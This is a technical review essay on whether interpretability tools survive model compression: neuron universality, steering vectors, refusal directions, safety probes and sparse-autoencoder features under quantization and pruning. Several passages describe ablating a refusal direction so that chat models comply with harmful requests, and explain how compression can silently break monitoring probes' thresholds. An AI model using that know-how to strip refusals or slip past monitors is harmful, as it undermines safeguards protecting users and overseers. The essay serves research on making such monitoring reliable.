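A unit can be privileged within one network and still not recur in another, because the architecture guarantees that each neuron computes something separately but does not determine what. The best evidence comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across models. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations.

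Exact rewrites can't explain why only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close match in other networks. Gurnee and colleagues compared every pair of neurons, so their order made no difference. Scaling a neuron's output by a positive factor doesn't change its correlations, and each half of a split neuron would correlate perfectly with the whole. The other 95% to 99% therefore respond differently from one network to the next, at least when neurons are compared one at a time.

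*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons, though a minority, appear early. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly worsened predictions.

Two networks can have the same concepts even when the correlation between their individual neurons is low. Suppose one network has a neuron for capital cities, and another has three neurons, for capitals in Europe, in Asia and elsewhere. If 3% of words are capitals, equally divided among the three groups, the single neuron's correlation with each of the three is only about 0.57, even though together they cover exactly the same words. Cammarata found something like this in image models of different sizes, where a small network has one neuron for cars and a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. A search for one-to-one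 counterparts would miss the relationship.

The GPT-2 result may also not hold for newer models. If neurons have become cleaner as architectures have improved, more of them might recur across seeds. Repeating the correlation test on several seeds of a recent gated model would check this directly.

Fine-tuning is a much easier case, because it keeps the neurons in position. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. They could use this to find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

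The roles that groups of features or neurons play may recur even where single neurons do not. Anthropic researchers used a learned dictionary of features to trace how one of the company's models names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues later did the same with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From 257 influential neurons they picked out 23, which fell into the same six groups as the earlier features, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. But the researchers chose the 23 by hand from neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, and they already knew the earlier categories. Steering the group for "state" also did not change the model's top answer.

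## Whether directions for probing and steering survive quantization

Rotating the residual stream can move a direction a long way, but anyone who knows the rotation can correct for it by applying the same rotation to the direction. Quantization can't be corrected this way because the small changes that rounding makes to activations differ for each prompt. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a direction has moved and whether tools built on it still work.

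The usual way to make a direction is to subtract one average from another. To find a refusal direction, for example, researchers run a chat model on *n* harmful requests and *n* harmless ones, record the activation *h* at one layer and token position, and compute

*r* = (average *h* over harmful requests) − (average *h* over harmless requests)

Researchers can use *r* as a probe or a steering vector, or they can ablate it by removing each activation's component along *r*. If *r* points along the first coordinate, ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). If adding *r* makes the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it makes the model comply with harmful ones, that is good evidence that *r* controls refusal.

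Taking the difference between two averages removes some rounding error. Suppose one coordinate averages 5 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones, so the difference is 2. If rounding adds 0.4 to that coordinate on every prompt, the difference is still 2. Errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt shrink in the average as the number of prompts grows. But if rounding adds 0.4 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones, the difference becomes 2.3, and using more prompts doesn't correct it.

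Some of this systematic error is unavoidable. Rounding changes a layer's weights from *W* to *W* + *E*, so the layer turns an incoming difference *r* into *Wr* + *Er*, and *Er* doesn't depend on *n*. If *Er* is 10.7% as long as *Wr*, matching the weight error that Varshney measured at 4 bits, and points in an unrelated direction, the new difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.994 with the old one. Errors can also build up over many layers, so although averaging is a reason to expect only modest movement, it doesn't guarantee it.

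### Extracting the vector again

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured how much quantization moves steering vectors in four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made vectors for sentiment in three of the models and for the length of the model's reasoning in all four. They did this at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and repeated it five times with fresh pairs of contrasting texts. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's vectors moved the most and Gemma 2 9B's the least.

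A cosine of 0.945 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. A push along the new vector has a component along the old one that is 94.5% as long as the push, and a perpendicular component about a third as long as the push.

Bhandari and Wade steered each version of the model with a vector extracted from that same version, so this is a fresh-search test. It shows that a 4-bit model has a direction much like the original's. A company that finds a vector at full precision and applies it to a 4-bit model needs a carry-over test, which Bhandari and Wade left for later work.

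They also measured how much steering lowers each version's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A rounded model might respond less to steering of the same strength, and so appear to be harmed less, so they steered each version at the strength that changed sentiment by a set amount. At 16 bits the score dropped by 2 to 5 percentage points. At 8 bits the drop was 1.0 point smaller on average, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger. This interval lies inside the 3-point margin they had chosen in advance for calling two drops equivalent. The 4-bit interval, from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 larger, is too wide to show whether the drops are equivalent.

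Rounding may damage the model more than the vector. Mistral 7B's unsteered GSM8K score fell from 0.545 at 16 bits to 0.480 at 8 bits and 0.365 at 4 bits. Steering appeared to lower the score by 8 points less at 4 bits than at 16 bits. Bhandari and Wade attribute this partly to the 4-bit model having less left to lose after its 18-point drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because steering lowered the 16-bit score by at most 5 points, so a difference of 8 means that it slightly raised the 4-bit score. The interval on the difference runs from 2.4 to 13.5 points, so some of it may be noise.

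The results for reasoning length suggest that even a vector's quirks can survive quantization. Steering towards longer reasoning lengthened it gradually until the models rambled without stopping. Steering towards shorter reasoning cut the length by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly produced nothing. Both patterns, and the strengths at which the output collapsed, were broadly the same at all three precisions.

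### The noise floor for cosine similarity

Varshney points out that cosines like these mean little unless they are compared with the noise floor, which is the cosine expected between two estimates of the same direction made from different prompts on one unchanged model.

The floor is easy to derive. Let the true direction be *r*, and let the two estimates be *r* + *e*₁ and *r* + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are random errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to *r* and to each other, so the dot product of the estimates is about ‖*r*‖². But each error makes its own estimate longer. If *V* is the noise variance of a single pair of prompts, added up over all coordinates, an estimate from *n* pairs has a squared length of about ‖*r*‖² + *V*/*n*. Therefore

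expected cosine ≈ ‖*r*‖² / (‖*r*‖² + *V*/*n*) = 1 / (1 + *s*/*n*), where *s* = *V*/‖*r*‖²

With *s* = 4 and *n* = 100, the expected cosine is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. With 1,000 pairs, it is 0.996. Sampling could account for all of the difference if the directions from a model and its rounded copy have a cosine of 0.96 and the researchers used 100 new pairs for the copy, but not if they used 1,000.

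Varshney's formula is 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates and ρ is the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. Two unmatched classes give *s* = 2*d*/ρ², and Varshney compares two halves of a sample, so each estimate uses only *n*/2 prompts per class. Substituting 2*d*/ρ² for *s* and *n*/2 for *n* in the 1/(1 + *s*/*n*) derived above gives the same formula. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the measured ρ implies an *s* of 0.8 to 2.8, depending on the layer, and the formula predicted the measured agreement to within 0.0008.

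Varshney describes the result as the agreement between two runs of the method, but each run used only half the sample, and two runs on full samples would agree better. At the noisiest layer, with 256 prompts per class, the halves agree to 0.978, while two full-size samples should agree to about 0.989.

Varshney argues that studies of compressed models should report these quantities, because a reader can't calculate the floor without them. They are also related to how well steering works. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, calculated a signal-to-noise ratio that is the inverse of *s* when the two sets of prompts are unmatched. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector changed the model's answers. Concepts with noisy vectors are therefore usually harder to steer, and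 a low cosine after rounding may show only that the original vector was noisy.

### When both versions see the same prompts

The floor above assumes the two estimates use different prompts. Most studies of quantization, including Bhandari and Wade's, run the same prompts through both versions of the model, so both estimates contain nearly the same sampling error. If rounding changed nothing, the cosine between them would be exactly 1, even with only two prompts.

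Rounding also adds noise of its own, because its effect varies from prompt to prompt. Let *q* be the ratio of this extra noise variance to ‖*r*‖². If the extra noise is unrelated to the sampling error, and the true direction hasn't moved, then

expected cosine ≈ √[(1 + *s*/*n*) / (1 + (*s* + *q*)/*n*)]

With *s* = 4, *q* = 1 and *n* = 100, this is 0.995. A measured cosine of 0.97 would then be strong evidence that the direction had moved, even though it is above the floor of 0.96 for independent prompts. A cosine below that floor is good evidence of movement, but a cosine above it is not evidence that the direction did not move.

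Varshney tested the Qwen model's refusal direction at each precision with the same 89 prompts per class. Its cosine with the full-precision direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. For comparison, Varshney randomly split the prompts in half 200 times inside the 4-bit model. The directions from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Varshney counts a direction as moved if its cosine is more than two standard deviations below this average, or below about 0.970 here. By this rule, the direction moved at 4 bits.

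The rule is stricter than it needs to be, because it compares full-size samples of shared prompts with half-size samples of different prompts. By the formula, even two independent full-size samples should agree to about 0.991, so the evidence that the direction moved at 4 bits is stronger than Varshney's margin suggests. At 8 bits, the rule can't detect a drop smaller than about 0.01, so Varshney reports no detected movement and does not claim that the direction was preserved.

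Bhandari and Wade also used the same pairs of texts to compute the vectors at each precision, so sampling noise alone can't explain why their cosines fall below 1. In all 21 of their comparisons, the 16-bit vector was closer to the 8-bit one than to the 4-bit one, as we would expect if rounding caused the differences. They drew five sets of pairs for each model, so comparing the five vectors at a single precision would show whether rounding changes a vector more than choosing new texts does.

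### Keeping the old vector

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether steering vectors carry over to quantized versions of Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B. The vectors were made from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and pushed the models towards less toxic text. Rounding to 4 bits moved the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages by 11% to 13% of its length, and rounding to 8 bits moved it by 2% to 3%. Even if all of the 4-bit movement were perpendicular to the original difference, the cosine between the old and new differences would still be above 0.99. Makarov also estimates that the 4-bit movement was at most about 1.5 times what an entirely new set of comments would cause.

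When Makarov applied full-precision vectors to the 4-bit models, the text was not significantly more toxic than with vectors refitted on those models. The same was true of two more elaborate methods that can push different tokens in different directions. The confidence intervals do not rule out that reusing the full-precision versions increases toxicity, by up to 14% of the level that remains after ordinary steering. As with Mistral, quantization changed the model more noticeably than it changed the steering tools. Without steering, the 4-bit Granite's text was 12% more toxic than the original's.

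Varshney tested whether refusal directions carry over to quantized models, scoring 45,000 completions, but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the automatic refusal detector against human judgement. Varshney does report that ablating the full-precision direction prevented a large share of refusals of harmful requests at every precision, and considers this effect too large for detector errors to explain.

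These results cover only two behaviours in small models, but they support what the high cosines suggest. A low cosine is weaker evidence that a vector will fail. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered Llama 2 7B about equally well.

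Researchers also need to know how often steering fails before quantization. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors worked on average but pushed 29% to 43% of samples the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. If a vector fails on a third of samples in a 4-bit model, it may have failed just as often before quantization.

### Frozen probes and their thresholds

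Quantization also has little effect on most probes. Duan, whose frozen probes often failed after fine-tuning, tested them on quantized models too, using 840 combinations of probe, layer, training sample and quantized model. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the family of quantization methods. Only 1.9% of the combinations lost 0.05 or more, and none fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe.

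However, AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, and a monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose a probe gives two harmless requests scores of 1 and 2 and two harmful ones scores of 3 and 4, and the monitor flags any score above 2.5. If rounding adds 2 to every score, the ranking and the AUC of 1 don't change, but the monitor now flags all four requests.

In Varshney's experiments on artificial data, a large shift in the probe's scores left the AUC unchanged at 0.804 but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal along the probe's direction, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Plotting the new scores against the old ones distinguishes the two problems, since a shift leaves the slope at 1 and a weaker signal lowers it. Duan's AUC results are therefore not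 enough to justify keeping an old threshold, although Varshney's experiments don't show how often real quantization causes either problem.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models in different 16-bit and 32-bit formats, a milder change than 4-bit rounding, and varied how many requests were processed together. This grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. For probes that read the end of a fixed prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed.

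When probes read text as the model generated it, a tiny rounding difference could change one word, and the rest of the reply would then diverge. Khatri found that 12.9% of verdicts changed when two runs had produced different text, but only 0.12% to 0.15% changed when the text matched. The probes themselves were stable, and the changed verdicts came mostly from the changed text. A team that tests a probe on a quantized model should therefore run the original and quantized models on the same text first, or it may blame the probe for a change in the reply.

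### The refusal direction and actual refusals

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed two Llama chat models by rounding the weights or pruning half of them. They then searched each compressed model for a refusal direction, trying many layers and token positions and keeping the vector that worked best. Every compressed model had a single direction that controlled refusal, so that finding held under both kinds of compression. The vector itself changed much less after rounding (cosine similarity with the original of 0.990 to 0.996) than after pruning (0.34 to 0.90).

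Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 training prompts of each kind, although Varshney says that their figure of 0.996 can't be interpreted because the sample size is unknown. If the noise in their Llama model resembles the noise at the best layer of Varshney's Qwen model, two independent samples of that size should agree to between 0.983 and 0.994, depending on which of two adjustments for the larger model is used. Rounding therefore seems to have changed this direction less than choosing new prompts would have.

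The low cosines after pruning are harder to interpret because, in four of the five pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original. Activations at different places in a network can represent the same thing differently, so some of the apparent change in direction may come from comparing vectors from two places. The fifth model kept the same layer and position and had the highest cosine of the five, 0.90.

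Chhabra and Khalili suggest that changes in the refusal direction explain why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones, but their own results fit this poorly. The refusal directions of two pruned versions of Llama 2 had almost the same cosine similarity with the original model's direction, 0.35 and 0.34. Yet the first version complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, close to the original model's 16%, while the second complied with 60%.

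Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested the connection between the direction and behaviour more directly, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and two test settings. After 4-bit rounding, one model complied with harmful requests more often in one setting, and another complied about 10 percentage points less often in the other setting. The third showed no significant change. The model that complied less also refused more harmless requests worded like harmful ones, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

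To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect, Kaya made copies of the two changed models with fake rounding errors, either by shuffling the real errors within small blocks of weights or by replacing them with random noise of equal size. The fake errors raised compliance in some copies and lowered it in others, with an average change close to zero. Scaling the real error up or down changed compliance roughly in proportion, and reversing its sign reversed the estimated effect. The changes therefore came from the specific pattern of rounding errors, not just their size. Another popular 4-bit format did not significantly change either model's refusal rate, so the rounding method matters here too.

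Kaya also measured where each version's activations lay along the original refusal direction. Rounding moved the activations towards refusal in the model that refused more and away from it in the model that complied more. But activations in the same 4-bit versions moved about as far, or further, in the setting where behaviour did not change. Activations in some other altered copies of one model also moved nearly as far, though those copies did not comply more often. In the other model, doubling the rounding error caused the largest drop in compliance but moved the activations away from refusal.

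All of this is consistent with the finding that the direction controls refusal. Adding or ablating the direction changes activations a lot, while rounding moves them only slightly and so probably affects only requests that the model was already close to deciding the other way. Rounding also alters the later layers, which turn the activation into words. An engineer who wants to know whether a 4-bit model still refuses harmful requests will learn more from counting its refusals than from measuring its activations along the refusal direction.

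## Whether sparse-autoencoder features survive rounding and pruning

Averaging over many prompts protects steering vectors from much of the rounding error, but features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) don't have this protection. Each feature has to activate on the right tokens, one token at a time, often from a weak signal. We should therefore expect rounding to disturb many features more than it disturbs something like a refusal direction.

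In the study that compared features with perplexity, Duan measured feature survival on two open models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each had a public SAE that reads the residual stream at one layer. Duan ran the same text through the original model and a rounded copy, then passed both sets of activations through the unchanged SAE. This gave each feature two activations per token, and its score was the correlation between them over 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan left out features that were active on fewer than one token in a thousand.

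This carry-over test uses the same SAE throughout, so randomness in SAE training can't affect the result. Comparing the original model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M features surviving | Gemma 2 2B features surviving | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
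| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Most of the losses at 6 bits are partial. Nearly half of Gemma's features fell below 0.9, but none fell below 0.5. At 4 bits, 54.7% fell below 0.5.

A simple model of noise shows why the losses look like this. Suppose a feature's activation varies across tokens with variance *S*, and rounding adds unrelated noise with variance *N*. Then

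correlation = 1 / √(1 + *N*/*S*)

Removing one bit doubles the spacing between the values a weight can take, which makes the noise variance about four times as large. If a feature's *N*/*S* is 0.01 at 8 bits, its correlations from 8 bits down to 4 are 0.995, 0.981, 0.928, 0.781 and 0.530. The feature survives at 6 bits and fails at 5, although the noise variance grows by about the same factor at every step. Gemma's average correlations fell similarly, from 0.966 to 0.943, 0.891, 0.764 and 0.494.

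The survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 allows noise with up to 23% of the signal's variance. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features survive at a threshold of 0.8, and 44.4% survive at 0.95.

Survival rates depend even more on the layer. Duan repeated the Pythia test two layers earlier as a check, and 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding there, compared with 62.4% at the main layer. At 5 bits the figures were 94.7% and 38.0%. Because survival differs this much between layers of the same rounded model, no single percentage describes how rounding affects a model's features. Fewer features probably survive at the later layer because errors build up from layer to layer.

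The experiment also used the simplest rounding method available. It gives each output channel one scale, set by the channel's largest weight, and doesn't calibrate on sample activations. Better methods might preserve more features at the same number of bits, but the experiment didn't test any.

### Strong features and weak ones

Feature failures are fairly easy to predict. Duan predicted which features would survive at 6 bits using four statistics from the original model, such as how often a feature is active and how strong its activation gets, with an AUC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. The best single predictor was the feature's highest activation. In Gemma, 5% of features survived in the quarter with the lowest highest activations, compared with 92% in the top quarter. The noise formula may explain this, since a strong feature has a large *S* and the same noise affects it less.

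If this explanation is right, other kinds of damage should affect the same features. Duan pruned the smallest 16% to 18% of each model's weights, enough to bring its perplexity close to that of the 6-bit version. Of the features that failed under rounding or pruning, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. If the two methods had broken features independently, those figures would have been about 24% and 37%. A team that relies on a particular feature can therefore estimate the risk before compressing the model by checking how strongly the feature activates.

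### How much perplexity misses

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but 18.7% of its features fell below the survival threshold. When Duan measured perplexity with longer contexts, it improved at 6 bits too, by 3.5%, although only about half of the features survived.

Gemma's improvement doesn't show that rounding can improve a model that is working normally, because Gemma was already predicting badly. Before any rounding, its perplexity was 459 by the first measure and 46 by the second, both very high for a model of this kind. One possible cause is that the text lacked the special marker that normally begins Gemma's input. The SAE may also have received unusual activations, which would affect Gemma's survival rates. Pythia's baseline of 68 is more plausible for such a small model, and its results show a smaller version of the same gap, with perplexity rising by only 2.3% at 7 bits while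 13.7% of features failed.

Perplexity also understates the loss of factual knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits and, in the main experiments, left the weights unchanged. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, but accuracy on factual questions answered without a reference text fell by 10% to 23%. The lost facts were mostly obscure. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models knew as one that all three knew.

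Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, which is mostly common patterns, so losing rare knowledge barely changes it. Still, in 33 of 34 comparisons between two settings of the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more factual accuracy. An engineer can therefore use perplexity to choose between two ways of rounding a model, but not to conclude that the chosen one did little harm. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the model's answers rather than its SAE features, so their results make hidden feature damage more plausible but do not confirm it.

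### Training a new dictionary on the pruned model

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new SAEs on pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to test whether the original features could be found again. They removed between 20% and 60% of the weights, choosing them by weight magnitude alone or, with Wanda, by magnitude and inputs together. They completed 22 runs, including runs on the unpruned models, and trained three to five SAEs with different seeds in each. A feature counted as surviving if its decoder vector and one in the new dictionary were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

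Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning did. With 30% of the weights removed, 67% of Gemma 3's features survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning. For Gemma 2, the figures were 79% and 21%. For Llama, with half the weights removed, they were 71% and 51%.

Neither pruning method always gave the lower perplexity. At 30% sparsity, Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 822 under Wanda and 333 under magnitude pruning, compared with 64 before pruning. This could be another case where feature survival and perplexity rank the methods differently, but something could also have gone wrong in applying Wanda to Gemma 3, because Wanda at the same sparsity raised Llama's perplexity only from 17.7 to 20.9.

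A more serious problem with the survival rates is that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched when Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different seeds. They point out that the match rates between original and pruned models, 50% to 80% for light pruning, are 18 to 29 times higher, and conclude that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

The gap is suspicious. If two independent SAEs on one model share at most 4% of their features, an independent SAE on a pruned copy should share about 4% or less with the original, because pruning should not make the dictionaries more similar. Something other than the model must have raised the figure to 80%, and the obvious candidate is a shared seed. The paper states that all comparisons across conditions use seed 0 as the reference. It doesn't say that both SAEs in each comparison started from seed 0, but that is the natural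 reading, and the numbers are hard to explain otherwise.

### How a shared seed creates matches

Two SAEs with the same seed and size start from identical random decoder vectors. Suppose both SAEs move the same starting vector in unrelated directions, until each trained vector has cosine similarity *c* with the original. The two trained vectors then have a similarity of about *c*². If *c* is 0.85, their similarity is about 0.72, and the pair counts as a match even though the SAEs have learned nothing in common.

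In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed that an SAE's training loss levels off while its decoder vectors are still near their random starting values. To see how much this matters, they trained SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs explained only about 6% less of the variance than ordinary ones of the same design, and their features scored just as well on an automatic test of interpretability.

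The SAEs in the pruning study were also trained on little data. Borobia and colleagues trained each one on activations from 1.5 million tokens, and in the main runs went through them about 27 to 55 times. Gerasimov and colleagues normally used a billion tokens.

A shared seed has probably misled researchers before. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why an earlier study managed to match features between neighbouring layers.

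The seed can't explain all of the pruning results, because it presumably stayed the same while the matches in Gemma 3 under Wanda fell from 84% at 20% sparsity to 17% at 60%. But the lower match rate might only mean that training had moved the decoder vectors further from their starting values, rather than that the model had lost those features. Borobia and colleagues could separate these explanations with SAEs they already have, by comparing seed 0 on the original model with seed 1 on the pruned one. They could also measure how far each decoder vector moved during training.

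### Getting a usable baseline

A comparison between different seeds could hardly show a loss from a baseline of 1% to 4%. But the baseline is not that low for SAEs in general. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, using the same threshold of 0.7. Their matching rule is more lenient, since it only requires some feature in the other SAE to be similar enough, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

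Three choices in SAE training affect the baseline:

- More training helps, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.
- Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features, as Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M.
- The rule that keeps most features inactive matters too. The now common TopK rule allows a fixed number of active features per token. The older method, which penalises activation strength, left only 0.3% of GPT-2 features almost never reappearing, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but it explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

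Another option is to pool features across seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They removed near-duplicates from the pooled features of several SAEs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Such a dictionary would be a better starting point for a fresh search on a pruned model, because a missing feature would more often mean that the model had changed.

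Not every feature can become stable this way, because two SAEs can divide the same subspace differently without either being wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. For features confined to a plane, it makes more sense to ask whether the plane survives compression than whether a particular direction does.

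### Whether rare features are tougher

Borobia and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. They sorted each original model's features into five groups by how often each feature was active. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common group. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell steadily from the rarest group to the most common. Their explanation is that common features depend on weights that many other features share, while rare features depend on more specialized ones.

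A shared seed could produce the same pattern. In a TopK SAE, a decoder vector is updated almost entirely on tokens where its feature is active. A rare feature gets fewer updates, so it may stay closer to its random starting value and therefore to its counterpart in the other dictionary. When the seeds differ, the pattern reverses. In the GPT-2 experiments, features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that nearly always reappeared. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features tended to be the ones no other SAE shared.

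The frozen-SAE test is better evidence because it involves no retraining. In both models Duan studied, features that were active more often failed more often, under rounding and under pruning, so rare features may well be more likely to survive. But frequency alone had a modest effect in this test compared with peak activation, which suggests that the fivefold difference in the retraining study is too large.

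This is consistent with the loss of obscure facts under activation rounding. A model might store an obscure fact in weak activations of many common features rather than in a rare feature of its own, which would make the fact fragile under either explanation.

### Keeping the old dictionary

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so many teams would prefer to keep using the one they have after compressing a model. In 2025, Gupte and colleagues tested whether an existing SAE could still be used on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B after removing half of each model's weights with Wanda. They tried the original SAE, a pruned version of it, and a new one trained on the pruned model.

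The SAE trained on the pruned Gemma reconstructed that model's activations better than the original SAE did. It explained 88% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 87% for the original, and 75% in the MLP output, compared with 63%. But it was often worse for interventions. The RAVEL test uses features to change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. When changing a city's country using features from the MLP output, the original SAE scored 0.55 and the new one scored 0.19. In the residual stream, the new SAE did better on cities and the original did better on Nobel prize winners.

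In the MLP comparison, the pruned model's prediction loss with no SAE inserted should be the same whichever SAE is evaluated, but the table gives 5.06 for the original SAE and 3.13 for the others. The original was probably evaluated under different conditions. The version of the original SAE with a quarter of its weights pruned doesn't have this discrepancy and still scored 0.47 on the city's country, so the advantage over the new SAE seems to be real.

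Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, offer a theory of when an old SAE keeps working. If pruning changes a layer's weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, its output on an input *x* shifts by Δ*Wx*. They call the average squared length of this shift the perturbation energy:

ε² = E‖Δ*Wx*‖²

In the earlier example, magnitude pruning removes the weight 0.08 and Wanda removes −0.23. If the inputs to these two weights have typical sizes of 10 and 1, removing 0.08 causes an error with energy (0.08 × 10)² = 0.64, while removing −0.23 causes one with energy (0.23 × 1)² ≈ 0.05. By this measure, magnitude pruning does about 12 times as much damage.

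Wanda also misestimates the damage from pruning because it ignores correlations between inputs. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.2 and −0.2, removing both weights doesn't change the output, but Wanda counts each removal as damage. A third method, SparseGPT, takes these correlations into account, so it ranks highest under the theory.

The main theorem limits how much worse the SAE's reconstruction can get. In terms of root-mean-square errors, it amounts to

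error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + *L*)ε

Here *L* is the most the SAE's output can move per unit of movement in its input. The 1 is there because the vector the SAE has to rebuild has moved, and the *L* because the SAE's output moves too. If the original error is 0.5, *L* is 2 and ε is 0.1, the new error is at most 0.8. The proof doesn't require the changed weights to become zero, so the same limit applies to rounding, although the paper leaves quantization for later work.

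The theorem requires a finite *L*, and the Gemma Scope SAEs in the main experiments don't seem to have one. They use the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs zero below a threshold and the input unchanged above it. If the threshold is 1, raising the input from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output from 0 to 1.01. Even an arbitrarily small step across the threshold raises the output by at least 1, so no finite *L* can bound the ratio of output change to input change.

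The experiments support the theory only in part. With half the weights removed, magnitude pruning did the most damage on most measures, as the theory predicts. But on Gemma 2 2B, the original SAEs worked slightly better after Wanda than after SparseGPT, explaining 86% of the variance compared with 85%. The middle layers also suffered most, although pruning caused the least perturbation energy within them. Gupte and colleagues suggest that the middle layers inherit errors from earlier ones. If so, using the theory to predict whether an SAE will work requires knowing the total change in the activations the SAE reads, not just the perturbation energy of the nearest layer.

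### Reconstruction, activation and effect

These studies measure three different things: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, which inputs a feature responds to, and whether ablating the feature changes the output. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an SAE has feature A for the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation and feature B for the second. In the original model, the first coordinate represents harmful requests and the second represents French text. If a changed model swaps the two coordinates, the SAE still reconstructs every activation perfectly, but A now responds to French. If the coordinates stay in place but later layers stop using the first one, A responds to the same requests as before, but ablating A no longer affects the output.

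Like AUC, correlation can hide a problem with a monitor's threshold. If A's activation halves on every token, the correlation between old and new activations is still exactly 1.

In real models too, an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately after pruning has broken the model. The official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained after Wanda had removed half of the model's weights, compared with 1.1% before. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable at this sparsity, but the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020, so it could hardly predict text.

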